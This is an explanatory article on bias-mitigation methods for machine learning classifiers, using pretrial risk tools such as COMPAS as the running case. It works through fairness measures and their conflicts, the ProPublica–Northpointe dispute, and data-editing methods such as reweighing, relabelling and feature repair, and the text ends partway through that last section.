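# Debiasing techniques for machine learning classifiers and the evidence that they work

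## What debiasing a classifier means

Debiasing, or bias mitigation, is any change to a machine learning system's training data, training procedure or decisions that aims to reduce a measured disparity between groups of people, usually defined by a protected attribute such as race, sex or age. Most of the research concerns classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories, such as loan applicants into likely and unlikely to repay, or defendants into high and low risk. Interest grew quickly after 2016, when journalists at ProPublica reported racial disparities in COMPAS, a commercial risk tool that American courts were using. Researchers have since published several hundred methods, but there is much less evidence on how they perform outside the laboratory.

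Developers build a classifier from records of past cases. Each record contains features, such as a person's age and number of earlier convictions, and a label, which is the outcome the developers want to predict. Training adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. For a new case, the model usually produces a number called the risk score, and anyone whose score is above a chosen threshold is flagged, or classified as high risk. Setting the threshold is a policy decision. A lower threshold flags more of the people who will go on to have the outcome, but also more people who will not.

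The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Risk Assessment Landscape*, a federal map of state practice, lists six stages at which American criminal justice officials score people: pretrial, jail, prison, release, parole and probation. Pretrial scores inform decisions about whether a person goes home before trial and under what supervision, while later scores inform decisions about parole, programmes and the intensity of supervision. At least one county in almost every state uses a pretrial tool, according to *National Landscape*, the summary of a database covering more than 1,000 counties.

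A widely used example is the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which the philanthropic organisation Arnold Ventures built from about 750,000 cases in 300 jurisdictions, according to *Statewide Validation of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in New Mexico*. It applies to adults who have been arrested and booked into jail and whose cases are still open. In the version described in TechShare's *Public Safety Assessment*, the magistrate has the scores at the hearing. *How the PSA Works*, a guide from APPR, the project that supports the tool's users, lists nine factors, which do not include race: age, the current charge, any pending charge, and parts of the person's record of convictions, incarceration and missed court dates. The factors yield one score from 1 to 6 for missing court, another for a new arrest, and a yes-or-no flag for a new violent arrest. Each locality writes its own table linking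 scores to release conditions, and APPR stresses that the judge makes the final decision. Still, people who have not yet been tried on the charge may be detained or given high bail when they score high on a pretrial tool, and released when they score low, according to Human Rights Watch's *What is pretrial incarceration and what are its negative impacts?*

### A worked example

Suppose a court releases 2,000 defendants, 1,000 from group A and 1,000 from group B, after a tool has scored them all. Over the following two years police rearrest 500 people in group A and 300 in group B. The tool had flagged 500 people in A, 300 of them correctly, and 300 people in B, 180 of them correctly. A confusion matrix sets such predictions against what happened:

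| | A: rearrested | A: not rearrested | B: rearrested | B: not rearrested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 300 | 200 | 180 | 120 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 300 | 120 | 580 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 300 | 700 |

Four rates follow from these counts, and most of the debate about fairness in classifiers turns on one or another of them.

| Rate | Definition | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of the group with the outcome | 50% | 30% |
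| True positive rate | Among people with the outcome, the share flagged | 60% | 60% |
| False positive rate | Among people without the outcome, the share flagged | 40% | 17% |
| Precision | Among flagged people, the share with the outcome | 60% | 60% |

A flag means the same thing in both groups, since three in five flagged people are later rearrested. The tool also flags the same fraction of future arrestees in each group. Yet a person who is not rearrested has a 40% chance of being flagged in group A and a 17% chance in group B. ProPublica criticised COMPAS for a gap of this kind, while the vendor defended the tool by citing its precision, the share of flagged people who are rearrested.

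### Where disparities come from

The gap in the example comes from unequal base rates and does not require any quirk in the software. If a tool flags 60% of future arrestees in each group, and 60% of the people it flags in each group are later arrested, it will wrongly flag a larger share of the group with the higher arrest rate.

Other disparities arise because a model simply predicts worse for one group. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split the gap in error between two groups into three parts:

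gap in error = | difference in variance + difference in bias + difference in noise |

Variance is the error that comes from training on one particular sample. It tends to be large for a group with few records, and collecting more records may fix it. Bias, in the narrow statistical sense used here, is the error that comes from a model too rigid to fit both groups, such as a straight line that fits the pattern in one group but misses a curve in the other. A more flexible model can help. Noise is the variation in outcomes that the available features cannot predict. If prior convictions predict future arrests well in one group and poorly in the other, the classifier will make more errors on the second group however much data the developers gather, and they will have to measure something new to reduce those errors.

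The distinction matters in practice because Chen and colleagues also prove that when noise differs between groups, a model can equalise expected errors only if it has extra information or makes worse predictions than the best available ones. They argue that most debiasing methods make predictions worse. That is hard to defend if nobody has checked whether more data would have equalised the errors. In one of their tests, on deaths in intensive care, accuracy for cancer patients differed by up to 20% between groups.

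Their analysis assumes the labels are correct, but labels can be wrong. Barocas and Selbst (2016), in *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, describe how an algorithm can learn the prejudices of earlier decision makers from their records, often with no obvious way to correct those records afterwards. Rearrest, for example, depends on where police look as well as on what people do. If police watch group A more closely, that explains some of the difference between the 50% and 30% base rates, and a model that reproduces the difference will still score as accurate.

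### Why deleting the attribute usually fails

Fairness through unawareness means removing a protected attribute, such as race, from the data. Policymakers often propose it, but *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025), a survey of fairness methods, judges it generally insufficient because permitted features can act as proxies, meaning they correlate with the protected attribute. Location is the standard example.

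Johndrow and Lum (2017), in *An algorithm for removing sensitive information*, measured the racial gap that remains when race is deleted from a model's inputs. They took the records that ProPublica had collected in Broward County, Florida, and trained a model to predict rearrest within two years from age, sex, adult prior offences and three counts of juvenile charges. Among people who were not rearrested, the model flagged 24% of African-Americans, 13% of Caucasians and 12% of Hispanics. All six features were statistically associated with race, most strongly the number of priors and age. A large gap therefore remains without race in the model, but Johndrow and Lum did not report a version with race included, so the result does not show how much deleting race changed the gap. Unequal base rates would produce some gap anyway, as in the example above.

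Zeng, Ustun and Rudin (2015), in *Interpretable Classification Models for Recidivism Prediction*, left race out of their models of reoffending, but this seems to have achieved little. Omitting race was standard practice, and a press release quoted by Johndrow and Lum gave the reason: "we do not want to punish people longer because of their race". The researchers were aiming for interpretability more than fairness, but they also found that adding race barely improved accuracy and that the remaining features predicted race fairly well. If the other columns already carry most of the relevant information, removing the race column changes little.

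A direct comparison with and without the attribute comes from Lamba, Rodolfa and Ghani (2021), in *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems*. They worked on four policy problems in which a model picks out people, buildings or projects for help or inspection, and they measured the gap in true positive rates, since being overlooked was the main harm. Models built for accuracy alone showed disparities of 30% to 100%. Deleting the protected attribute had these effects:

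| Problem | Attribute deleted | Effect on the disparity |
|---|---|---|
| School crowdfunding in the US | Poverty level | Somewhat smaller |
| School dropout in El Salvador | Age relative to grade | Somewhat smaller, with a moderate loss of precision |
| Housing inspections in San Jose | Median income | None |
| Mental health outreach in Johnson County, Kansas | Race | Slightly larger |

Four problems is a small sample, and some of the attributes are unusual. Even so, a remedy that can widen the gap as well as narrow it is unreliable.

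The Kansas result makes sense because the attribute can contribute useful information to a prediction. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) gives an example from Broward County, where women reoffend at lower rates than men with similar criminal histories. Leaving sex out of COMPAS scores therefore makes them overstate women's risk.

California has lately tried the same idea on human readers. A 2022 law requires prosecutors to make a first charging decision from police narratives with race, names and skin colour redacted. Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, tested how much racial information remains after redaction, using 1,445 police reports from 36 states. A language model rated each narrative for many kinds of racial cues, and the researchers then withheld the cues that each redaction rule would remove. They measured the chance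 of correctly ranking a non-White arrestee above a White one from the same county, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The chance was 0.82 for full narratives and 0.70 after the redactions the law requires. Also removing locations and further physical details lowered it to 0.63, compared with 0.53 for a baseline that used little more than the alleged offence and the county's demographics. The required redactions therefore remove much of the racial signal, but much of it remains. Walia and colleagues acknowledge that experienced prosecutors might guess better or worse than the software.

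### Three points of intervention

Since deletion is unreliable, researchers have looked for methods that act on the disparity itself. They group these methods by the stage they change. Pre-processing alters the training data, for instance by resampling records, changing labels or transforming features until they no longer reveal the group. In-processing alters the training, typically by adding a penalty for disparity to the quantity that training minimises, or by ruling out models whose disparity exceeds a limit. Post-processing leaves the trained model unchanged and adjusts its scores or thresholds, for example by setting a higher cut-off for group A than for group B.

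The choice of technique depends partly on who has access to the model and its training data. A county that buys a finished risk tool cannot retrain it and may never see the training data, so it can use only post-processing. But setting separate thresholds requires the court to know each defendant's group and deliberately treat the groups differently, a practice already addressed in American law.

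*50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces this history through educational and employment testing. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed discrimination by larger employers and by bodies receiving federal money, and people immediately began to ask whether standard tests violated it. Anne Cleary of the Educational Testing Service proposed that a test is biased against a group if a single prediction line for everyone consistently underpredicts that group's later performance. She applied this definition to SAT scores and college grades at three institutions and found little evidence of bias. Robert Thorndike objected in 1971 that fairness is a property of how a test is used, and that fair selection might need different cut-offs for different groups. By 1976 psychometricians had formulated several of the criteria that computer scientists later reinvented, and had shown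 that some of them conflict.

Then the theoretical work largely stopped. Hutchinson and Mitchell attribute this to the competing definitions, because nobody had clear grounds for choosing among them. Practical efforts continued for a while. In 1981 the United States Employment Service began to rank each test-taker only against others of the same ethnic group, a form of post-processing that became known as race-norming. Public debate began only after the practice was introduced. It was fierce, and Congress banned race-norming in the Civil Rights Act of 1991.

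Computer scientists took up the problem from about 2009. In *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers*, Hort, Chen and colleagues (2022) found fewer than ten publications a year up to 2016, then 20 in 2017 and 46 in 2018. By their last search, in July 2022, they had found 341 in total. Of these, 212 used in-processing, 123 pre-processing and 56 post-processing, with papers that combine approaches counted more than once. The survey covers only tabular data, the rows and columns of a spreadsheet, so it leaves out methods solely for images or free text. The totals show how much research each approach has received, not how well it works.

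### What a claim of success has to answer

If a vendor says it has debiased the tool in the worked example, one has to ask which disparity fell. The tool already had equal precision and equal true positive rates across the two groups, so the vendor could truthfully have advertised either before changing anything. If the gap in false positive rates fell, one also has to ask who benefited. The vendor could close that gap by flagging another 160 people in group B who would never have been rearrested, which would raise B's false positive rate from 17% to 40% and help no one in group A. Raising the threshold for group A would spare some of its 200 wrongly flagged members, but the tool would then miss some of the 300 it had flagged correctly. A single accuracy figure can hide who is harmed by those misses.

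The data the vendor used also matters. Many methods have been tested on only a few public benchmark datasets, including COMPAS, and Lamba and colleagues doubt that these reflect the constraints of real problems. A method that closes a gap on old records may not close it for next year's defendants, and if the arrests in the data are themselves skewed, error rates that look equal may not be. Finally, it matters whether debiasing changed how anyone was treated. A judge who receives a PSA score may follow it, ignore it, or follow it more readily for some defendants than for others, so a fairer score can leave the pattern of detention unchanged.

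## How group disparity is measured and why the measures conflict

Most measures of group disparity compare one rate from the confusion matrix across groups. Some count everyone in the group, while others count only the people who go on to have the outcome, only those who do not, or only those the tool flags. A tool can therefore look fair on one measure and unfair on another, and this is almost unavoidable when base rates differ between groups.

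### The standard measures

Researchers usually report disparity as the size of a difference between two groups. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Software Fairness Dilemma*, give the formulas for three common versions. Write F for the share of a group that the tool flags, TPR for the true positive rate and FPR for the false positive rate:

statistical parity difference = | F(A) − F(B) |

equal opportunity difference = | TPR(A) − TPR(B) |

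average odds difference = | ½ × [ (TPR(A) − TPR(B)) + (FPR(A) − FPR(B)) ] |

Two other criteria are conditions that a tool either meets or fails:

equalised odds: TPR(A) = TPR(B) and FPR(A) = FPR(B)

calibration within groups: P(outcome | score s, group A) = P(outcome | score s, group B), for every score s

The worked example from the previous section gives these results, with differences in percentage points:

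| Measure | Group A | Group B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity difference | 50% flagged | 30% flagged | 20 points |
| Equal opportunity difference | TPR 60% | TPR 60% | 0 points |
| Average odds difference | TPR 60%, FPR 40% | TPR 60%, FPR 17% | 11 points |
| Equalised odds | TPR 60%, FPR 40% | TPR 60%, FPR 17% | Fails on the FPR |
| Calibration within groups | Rearrest rate 60% if flagged, 40% if not | Rearrest rate 60% if flagged, 17% if not | Fails among the unflagged |

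Statistical parity requires a classifier to select the same share of each group, whatever the members later do. This can make sense in hiring or admissions, where an employer or college may want or be legally required to select at equal rates across groups. It is harder to defend for predictions of crime. If 50% of group A and 30% of group B are rearrested, a tool that predicted rearrest perfectly would still show a 20-point difference in the share flagged.

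Equal opportunity requires that the tool miss people who have the outcome equally often in both groups. This is useful when a flag brings help, but when a flag brings detention, the measure leaves out everyone the tool flags wrongly. Its meaning also depends on which outcome the researchers call positive. Here a flag is positive, but Chen and colleagues treat the favourable outcome as positive, which for COMPAS means no reoffending. With that coding, the equal opportunity difference in the example is 23 points instead of zero, because the tool leaves unflagged 60% of people without a rearrest in group A and 83% in group B.

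Equalised odds requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates across groups, so it protects both people whose true outcome is positive and people whose true outcome is negative. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposed it partly because a perfect predictor always satisfies it, unlike statistical parity, and because a model that is accurate only for the majority violates it. The average odds difference averages the gaps in the two rates, so gaps in opposite directions can cancel out. If one group has a true positive rate 10 points higher and a false positive rate 10 points lower, the average odds difference is zero even though equalised odds is badly violated.

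Calibration requires that each score correspond to the same rearrest rate in every group. Otherwise, a judge has a reason to interpret a score of 7, for example, differently depending on the defendant's group. Equal precision, also known as predictive parity, requires that the people above the threshold, taken together, have the same rearrest rate in each group. Calibrated scores can fail this condition because the flagged people in one group may have higher scores on average than those in the other. The worked example has equal precision, but its output is not calibrated if the judge sees only "flagged" or "not flagged".

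### Why unequal base rates force a choice

The link between precision and error rates is a matter of arithmetic. Take a group of N people with base rate p. There are pN people with the outcome, and the tool correctly flags TPR × pN of them. If precision is PPV, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for every correct one. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the (1 − p)N people without the outcome gives the identity that Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used to explain the COMPAS results:

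FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

In the worked example precision and the true positive rate are both 0.6 in each group, so only the base rate differs:

Group A: 0.5/0.5 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.6 = 0.40

Group B: 0.3/0.7 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.6 = 0.17

No redesign of the software can equalise precision, true positive rates and false positive rates across the groups all at once. The vendor could hold precision at 60% and lower group A's false positive rate to 17%, but the tool would identify only 26% of that group's future arrestees instead of 60%. The vendor could instead wrongly flag another 160 people in group B, which would achieve equalised odds but lower precision in that group from 60% to 39%.

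Chouldechova calculates that matching COMPAS's false positive rate for Black defendants to the rate for White defendants, while keeping precision equal, would raise the share of Black reoffenders it misses from 28% to about 70%. Letting precision differ, for example by setting separate cut-offs, may therefore be preferable in some cases. Even a small difference in precision allows a wide range of error rates.

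Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem about scores before anyone applies a threshold. They consider three conditions. The first is strict calibration within groups, meaning that among people with a score of 0.3, for example, 30% in each group have the outcome. The second is that people with the outcome have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that the average score of people without the outcome is also equal across groups. A tool can satisfy all three only if the groups have equal base rates or it predicts perfectly.

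A short calculation shows why. Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate. Let y be the average score of people with the outcome and x the average score of everyone else. Then p = p × y + (1 − p) × x, which rearranges to

x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y)

The second and third conditions require the same x and y in both groups. If p differs between the groups, this is possible only with perfect prediction (y = 1 and x = 0). For example, if the base rates (p) are 0.5 in group A and 0.3 in group B, and future arrestees in both groups have an average score (y) of 0.6, calibration requires everyone else's average score (x) to be 0.40 in group A and 0.17 in group B. These numbers match the earlier ones because both results depend on the ratio p/(1 − p).

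Neither exception offers much practical help. Equal base rates make it possible to meet all three conditions but do not guarantee it. One way to meet them is to give every person the same score, which doesn't help a judge distinguish between people. Perfect prediction is unattainable in criminal justice. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that a tool can nearly satisfy all three conditions only if the groups' base rates are nearly equal or its predictions are nearly perfect. The theorem applies to any way of assigning scores, so a panel of human experts would face the same conflict.

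### The COMPAS dispute

*Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), ProPublica's May 2016 investigation of COMPAS, began the argument that prompted much of this work. It opens with two arrests in Broward County, Florida. COMPAS scored an 18-year-old Black woman as high risk after she picked up a child's bicycle and scooter, worth $80 in all. It scored a 41-year-old White man as low risk after he stole $86.35 worth of tools, although he had convictions for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery. Two years later, she had no new charges and he was in prison for a warehouse burglary.

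Two cases cannot show a pattern, so the reporters also obtained the scores of everyone assessed in the county in 2013 and 2014. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how they kept pretrial assessments, matched them to court records by name and date of birth, and checked for a new arrest within two years. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and the reporters counted anything above 4, the company's "medium" and "high" bands, as higher risk.

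| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No rearrest within two years | 1,795 | 1,488 |
| of whom scored medium or high | 805 (45%) | 349 (23%) |
| Rearrest within two years | 1,901 | 966 |
| of whom scored low | 532 (28%) | 461 (48%) |
| All scored medium or high | 2,174 | 854 |
| of whom rearrested | 1,369 (63%) | 505 (59%) |

ProPublica relied on the finding that, among defendants who were not rearrested, 45% of Black defendants and 23% of White defendants had received a higher-risk score. Among defendants who did reoffend, White defendants were more likely than Black defendants to have received a low score.

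Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, responded by pointing to the bottom row of the table. Defendants scored as higher risk were rearrested at about the same rate for both races, 63% and 59%. ProPublica reported that the company considered the share of wrong predictions to be of "no practical use to a practitioner in a criminal justice agency". One reason for that view is that a judge at a hearing knows the defendant's score but not whether the defendant will reoffend, so the judge can use precision directly but cannot use a false positive rate. Northpointe also said that the gap in error rates naturally resulted from applying an unbiased rule to groups with different distributions of scores.

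Both calculations were correct. For Black defendants, ProPublica divided the number wrongly flagged by the number not rearrested (805 out of 1,795), while Northpointe divided the number correctly flagged by the total flagged (1,369 out of 2,174). The base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for White defendants, so by the identity above, roughly equal precision meant that the false positive rates, the false negative rates or both had to differ. The identity alone does not determine the size of the gap. If precision and true positive rates had been equal across the races, the Black false positive rate would have been 1.6 times the White one. It was 1.9 times as high because COMPAS also flagged a larger share of Black reoffenders, 72% against 52%.

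ProPublica accepted that Black defendants' higher rearrest rate would put more of them in the higher-risk group, but replied that COMPAS had flagged 59% of Black defendants when 51% reoffended, and 35% of White defendants when 39% did. This argument is weaker than it looks because a flag shows only that a score is above the cut-off, and a well-calibrated tool with a low cut-off will flag more people than police later rearrest. ProPublica also wrongly described 45% as the share of higher-risk Black defendants who were misclassified. That share was 37%, while 45% was the share of Black defendants who did not reoffend but were flagged as higher risk.

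*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a data-processing error that left too many reoffenders in the two-year dataset. Correcting it lowers the overall reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2% and changes precision, but barely affects the false positive and false negative rates. Chouldechova found that the gap persists at a cut-off of 7, higher than the reporters used, and also among defendants with few or no prior offences.

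The claim that COMPAS is calibrated also has a weakness. In ProPublica's table, 35% of Black defendants with low scores were rearrested, compared with 29% of White defendants with low scores. Han, Greenewald and Shah (2025), in *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms*, tested such differences over time and found no significant racial difference within the risk bands at first, but one emerged in the low-risk band after about nine months. It remained when they compared people with identical scores. Whether COMPAS counts as calibrated therefore depends partly on the length of the follow-up period.

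### Should debiasing aim for equal error rates?

*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* presents the most developed case against trying to equalize false positive rates across groups. Suppose a court knows each defendant's true risk of violent crime and would accept detaining four people to prevent one such crime. It should then detain anyone whose risk is above 25%, whatever their race. This rule holds everyone to the same standard, but it will generally produce unequal false positive rates, because those rates depend on how risk is distributed within each group as well as on the threshold.

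Suppose a court sees 100 defendants with a 60% risk of offending and 100 with a 10% risk, and detains only the first group. On average, it wrongly detains 40 of the 130 people who would not have offended, a false positive rate of 31%. Police then start enforcing minor drug laws and arrest another 200 people with a 10% risk, all of whom the court releases. The false positive rate falls to 13%, although nobody has been treated better. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. An error rate averages over everyone, including people far from the detention threshold, while fairness at the threshold depends on how the court treats people close to it.

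Equalising error rates also generally conflicts with holding everyone to the same threshold. In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) looked for the detention rule that prevents the most violent crime after subtracting the cost of detention. With no fairness constraint, the best rule applies one risk threshold to everyone. If the rule must equalise detention rates or false positive rates across races, the best version generally needs a different threshold for each race.

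On the Broward data, *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* estimates that equal false positive rates would require detention thresholds of 31% for Black defendants and 17% for White defendants, instead of 25% for both. (One sentence in the 2018 text reverses the two numbers, which contradicts the paper's conclusion that White defendants would face the stricter rule.) The court would then detain some White defendants whom the common threshold would release, and release some Black defendants whom it would detain. If the victims of those released mostly live in the same communities as they do, those communities would bear the harm from any new offenses.

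An even worse way to equalize false positive rates is to make one group's scores less accurate. The 2018 analysis did this to Black defendants' risk scores by replacing high and low scores with averages. Their false positive rate fell to match the White rate, but the scores then ranked a Black reoffender above a Black non-reoffender only 57% of the time, down from 76%, so which Black defendants were detained depended largely on chance.

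These are strong reasons not to treat parity as an end in itself, but the gap still matters because false positive rates show who bears the mistakes. Chouldechova proves that if a high score brings a fixed extra penalty, the racial gap in average penalty among people who do not reoffend equals that penalty multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If a flag in the worked example meant 30 more days in jail, people who would not have been rearrested would serve an average of 12 extra days in group A and 5 in group B. The statistician Andrew Gelman similarly told ProPublica that a score can be unbiased from the sentencer's point of view but biased from the defendant's.

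*Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, an article in the Virginia Law Review, takes a middle position. It argues that precision concerns what to believe about a person, whereas fairness usually concerns how to act, and it recommends comparing the ratio of false positives to false negatives across groups. A difference in that ratio is a reason to suspect unfairness but does not establish it. In the worked example, the ratio is 1 in both groups. For COMPAS, it was about 1.5 for Black defendants and 0.8 for White defendants, so errors were more often too harsh than too lenient for Black defendants, and the reverse for White defendants.

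The argument for a single threshold also assumes that the estimated risks are accurate and that detention is equally harmful to everyone. Either assumption may not hold, and the first is doubtful if police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* acknowledges both problems and also shows that calibration alone does not prevent discrimination. A bank could score applicants only by postcode, ignoring income and credit history. If Black and White residents of each area default at similar rates, the scores are calibrated, yet the bank can use them to refuse creditworthy Black applicants in poorer areas.

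Ordinary people's views of fairness may depend on why the groups differ. Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, asked 85 people to rate hypothetical cancer-detection models. Participants preferred equal accuracy when they had no information about how well models worked for each race separately, or when models worked equally well for each. When cancer was harder to predict for one race, they often rated a model that kept the difference in accuracy as fairer. The participants came mainly from technical and student networks, and the scenarios did not involve jail, so the result may not apply to courts.

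### Fairness between individuals

A tool can meet any of the group criteria and still treat two very similar people differently. Individual fairness instead requires that similar people be treated similarly. Deciding who counts as similar is difficult, and *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* notes that the 2012 paper that introduced the idea to machine learning did not settle how to do so. If similarity means equal risk, the criterion leads back to a single risk threshold for everyone.

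A classifier is counterfactually fair if a person's prediction would be the same had that person belonged to another group. Testing this takes more than changing the race column, because a different race might also have meant a different neighbourhood, different policing and a different arrest record. *Fairness and Machine Fairness* points out that a prediction fails the test if any variable it uses is sensitive to the protected attribute, a standard that few criminal risk tools could meet. The result also depends on a causal model of what race affects, which arrest data alone cannot provide. Han and colleagues note a deeper objection, that treating race as something one could change while keeping the rest of a person's life fixed ignores its social meaning.

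### Choosing the measure before the test

Suppose the vendor in the worked example raises the threshold for group A until the tool flags 300 people in that group instead of 500, and 210 of those 300 are later rearrested. Nothing changes for group B.

| Gap between the groups | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged (statistical parity difference) | 20 points | 0 points |
| False positive rate | 23 points | 1 point |
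| Average odds difference | 11 points | 9 points |
| True positive rate (equal opportunity difference) | 0 points | 18 points |
| Precision | 0 points | 10 points |

The vendor could say the change eliminated a disparity, while a critic could object that it created another. In group A, the tool no longer flags 110 people who would not have been rearrested, but it now misses 90 more who would have been. Whether that is an improvement depends on what a flag leads to. If it leads to detention, the false positive rate matters most to the people wrongly flagged. If it leads to help, as in the problems Lamba and colleagues studied, the true positive rate is the more natural measure, and by it the change made things worse.

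Legislators have sometimes tried to write a fairness measure into law. A 2019 Idaho bill would have required pretrial tools to have equal error rates across groups, but it never passed. The later, rewritten version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* cites the bill as a warning and recommends weighing the consequences of each policy directly instead of imposing a formula. In its college admissions example, several popular fairness criteria would lead to a class both less diverse and less well prepared than the college could otherwise admit. An evaluator who takes this advice still has to decide which consequences count and how much, as Amsterdam's officials did when they built a model to screen welfare applications.

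The designers of a debiasing test need to name and justify their measure before they see any results for the test to be informative. Otherwise, they can pick whichever measure improved. They should also publish the full confusion matrix for each group, before and after debiasing, so that others can calculate the remaining measures.

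## Methods that change the training data

Because pre-processing changes only the data, developers can train any kind of model afterwards. Most pre-processing methods aim at statistical parity, which means that the model flags similar shares of each group. They edit the training data so that rearrest no longer depends on group, or so that the features no longer reveal the group. The trained model may still flag different shares, because these methods affect its predictions only through the training data.

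### Weights, labels and samples

Reweighing gives each training record a weight that depends only on the person's group (a) and label (y). Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, take the share of records that would have that combination if group and label were unrelated, and divide it by the actual share:

w(a, y) = P(a) × P(y) / P(a, y)

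In the worked example, half of the 2,000 defendants belong to group A, and police rearrest 40% of all defendants. If rearrest were unrelated to group, rearrested members of A would make up 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% of the records. They actually make up 25%, so each of them gets a weight of 0.20/0.25 = 0.8. The other weights follow in the same way:

| | A: rearrested | A: not rearrested | B: rearrested | B: not rearrested |
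|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records | 500 | 500 | 300 | 700 |
| Weight | 0.80 | 1.20 | 1.33 | 0.86 |
| Weighted count | 400 | 600 | 400 | 600 |

After weighting, both groups have a rearrest rate of 40%, which is still the rate for the whole dataset. During training, the penalty for an error on a record grows with its weight, so missing a future arrestee in group B carries a larger penalty than missing one in group A.

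Reweighing requires data on each person's group during training but not afterwards. Kamiran and Calders designed all their methods to work without this data once the model is in use, partly because basing decisions on group membership can expose an organisation to claims of reverse discrimination. That makes reweighing attractive to public bodies, and Amsterdam's officials used it on their welfare model.

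For learning algorithms that cannot handle weights, Kamiran and Calders draw a new sample with the same proportions as the weighted data. In this example, they would drop 100 rearrested people from group A and 100 people without a rearrest from group B, and duplicate 100 records in each of the other two cells. The simple version picks these records at random. Preferential sampling uses a model to rank everyone by predicted outcome, then drops or duplicates the records closest to the decision boundary, on the theory that past prejudice mostly affected borderline cases.

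Relabelling, which Kamiran and Calders call "massaging", reaches the same counts by changing the outcomes on record. The number of labels to switch in each group is

M = gap in base rates × N(A) × N(B) / N = 0.2 × 1,000 × 1,000 / 2,000 = 100

The method uses a ranking model to choose which labels to change. In group A, it takes the 100 rearrested people with the lowest predicted risk and records them as not rearrested. In group B, it takes the 100 people with the highest predicted risk among those not rearrested and records them as rearrested. This can make sense in hiring, where the label is an employer's past decision and the employer may have been prejudiced. It is much harder to defend for rearrest, because the edited data would include 100 rearrests that never happened, assigned to people chosen only because a model trained on the original data predicted that they were likely to be arrested.

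Kamiran and Calders also calculate how much accuracy is lost by reaching parity if the labels are right. For a perfect predictor, narrowing the gap by one percentage point lowers accuracy by at least one point times the smaller group's share of the population, or half a point here. A tool that correctly predicted every rearrest would have to get 200 of the 2,000 defendants wrong to flag the two groups at equal rates. Real models can lose less accuracy because they change their uncertain predictions first, and some of those were already wrong.

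The researchers tested the methods on American census records, predicting who earns more than $50,000 a year, and measured the statistical parity gap between men and women. With a nearest-neighbour model, which copies the outcomes of the most similar past cases, preferential sampling cut the gap from 17.9 points to 0.1. With a decision tree, it cut the gap from 16.5 points to 3.3, while accuracy fell from 86.1% to 84.3%. Deleting sex from the data did not reduce the tree's gap, which was 16.7 points, although on Dutch census data deletion alone roughly halved the gap, from 35 points to 18. The researchers altered only the training records and tested on unaltered ones, which is the right way to do it, so the remaining 3.3 points show that a model trained on balanced data can still make slightly unbalanced predictions.

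### Why balanced data can give unbalanced predictions

The failure can be much larger. Suppose a new model for the same 2,000 defendants uses only one feature, whether the person has a long criminal record. In both groups, 70% of people with long records are later rearrested, compared with 20% of those with short ones. Group A has 600 people with long records and group B has 200, so the base rates are still 50% and 30%.

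| | Original data | Reweighed data |
|---|---|---|
| Score for a long record | 70% | 66% |
| Score for a short record | 20% | 23% |
| Share of group A flagged at a 50% threshold | 60% | 60% |
| Share of group B flagged at a 50% threshold | 20% | 20% |

Reweighing made the rearrest rates in the training data exactly equal across groups but did not change any decisions, because a long record still predicts rearrest within each group and group A still has three times as many long records. The weights remove the association between group and outcome but not the one between group and features.

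Reweighing removes the predictive value of pure proxies. If a postcode predicts rearrest only because it reveals a person's group, it no longer predicts rearrest in the reweighted data, so using it does not improve the model's predictions. Most features in criminal justice, such as prior arrests, are only partly proxies, and reweighing cannot separate the information they carry about group from the rest.

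The effect of reweighing also depends on the threshold. At a cut-off of 68%, the tool would flag everyone in the table with a long record before reweighing and nobody afterwards. The vendor could then report perfect parity, even though the tool would be useless. Lowering the cut-off to 50% to make it useful again would restore the full 40-point gap without changing the training data.

Reweighing can also have little effect on very flexible models. A weight multiplies the penalty for an error, so it makes no difference on a training record that the model already fits perfectly, where the penalty is zero. Models that can nearly memorise their training data may therefore make much the same predictions with or without weights. Reweighing has the most effect on simple models, which have to trade errors on some people against errors on others.

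### Making the features comparable

If unequal features carry the gap into the predictions, an obvious response is to change the features. *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2014) starts from the 80% rule in American employment guidance, under which a selection process is suspect if one group's success rate is less than 80% of another's. If success means not being flagged, the tool in the worked example would fail, because the rates are 50% for group A and 70% for group B, a ratio of 71%. The paper proposes testing a dataset by trying to predict the protected attribute from all the other features. If nobody can do better than chance, no classifier that uses those features can select the groups at different rates.

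Their remedy, the disparate impact remover, replaces each value of a feature with the value typical of that rank across the groups:

new value = median over groups of the value at rank r, where r is the person's rank within their own group

Suppose the person at the 80th percentile for prior arrests has six in group A and two in group B. With two groups the median is the midpoint, so both people get a value of four. Everyone keeps their place within their own group, and the two groups' distributions become identical. Developers can also make a partial repair, which moves each value only part of the way. A half repair would give these two people values of five and three.

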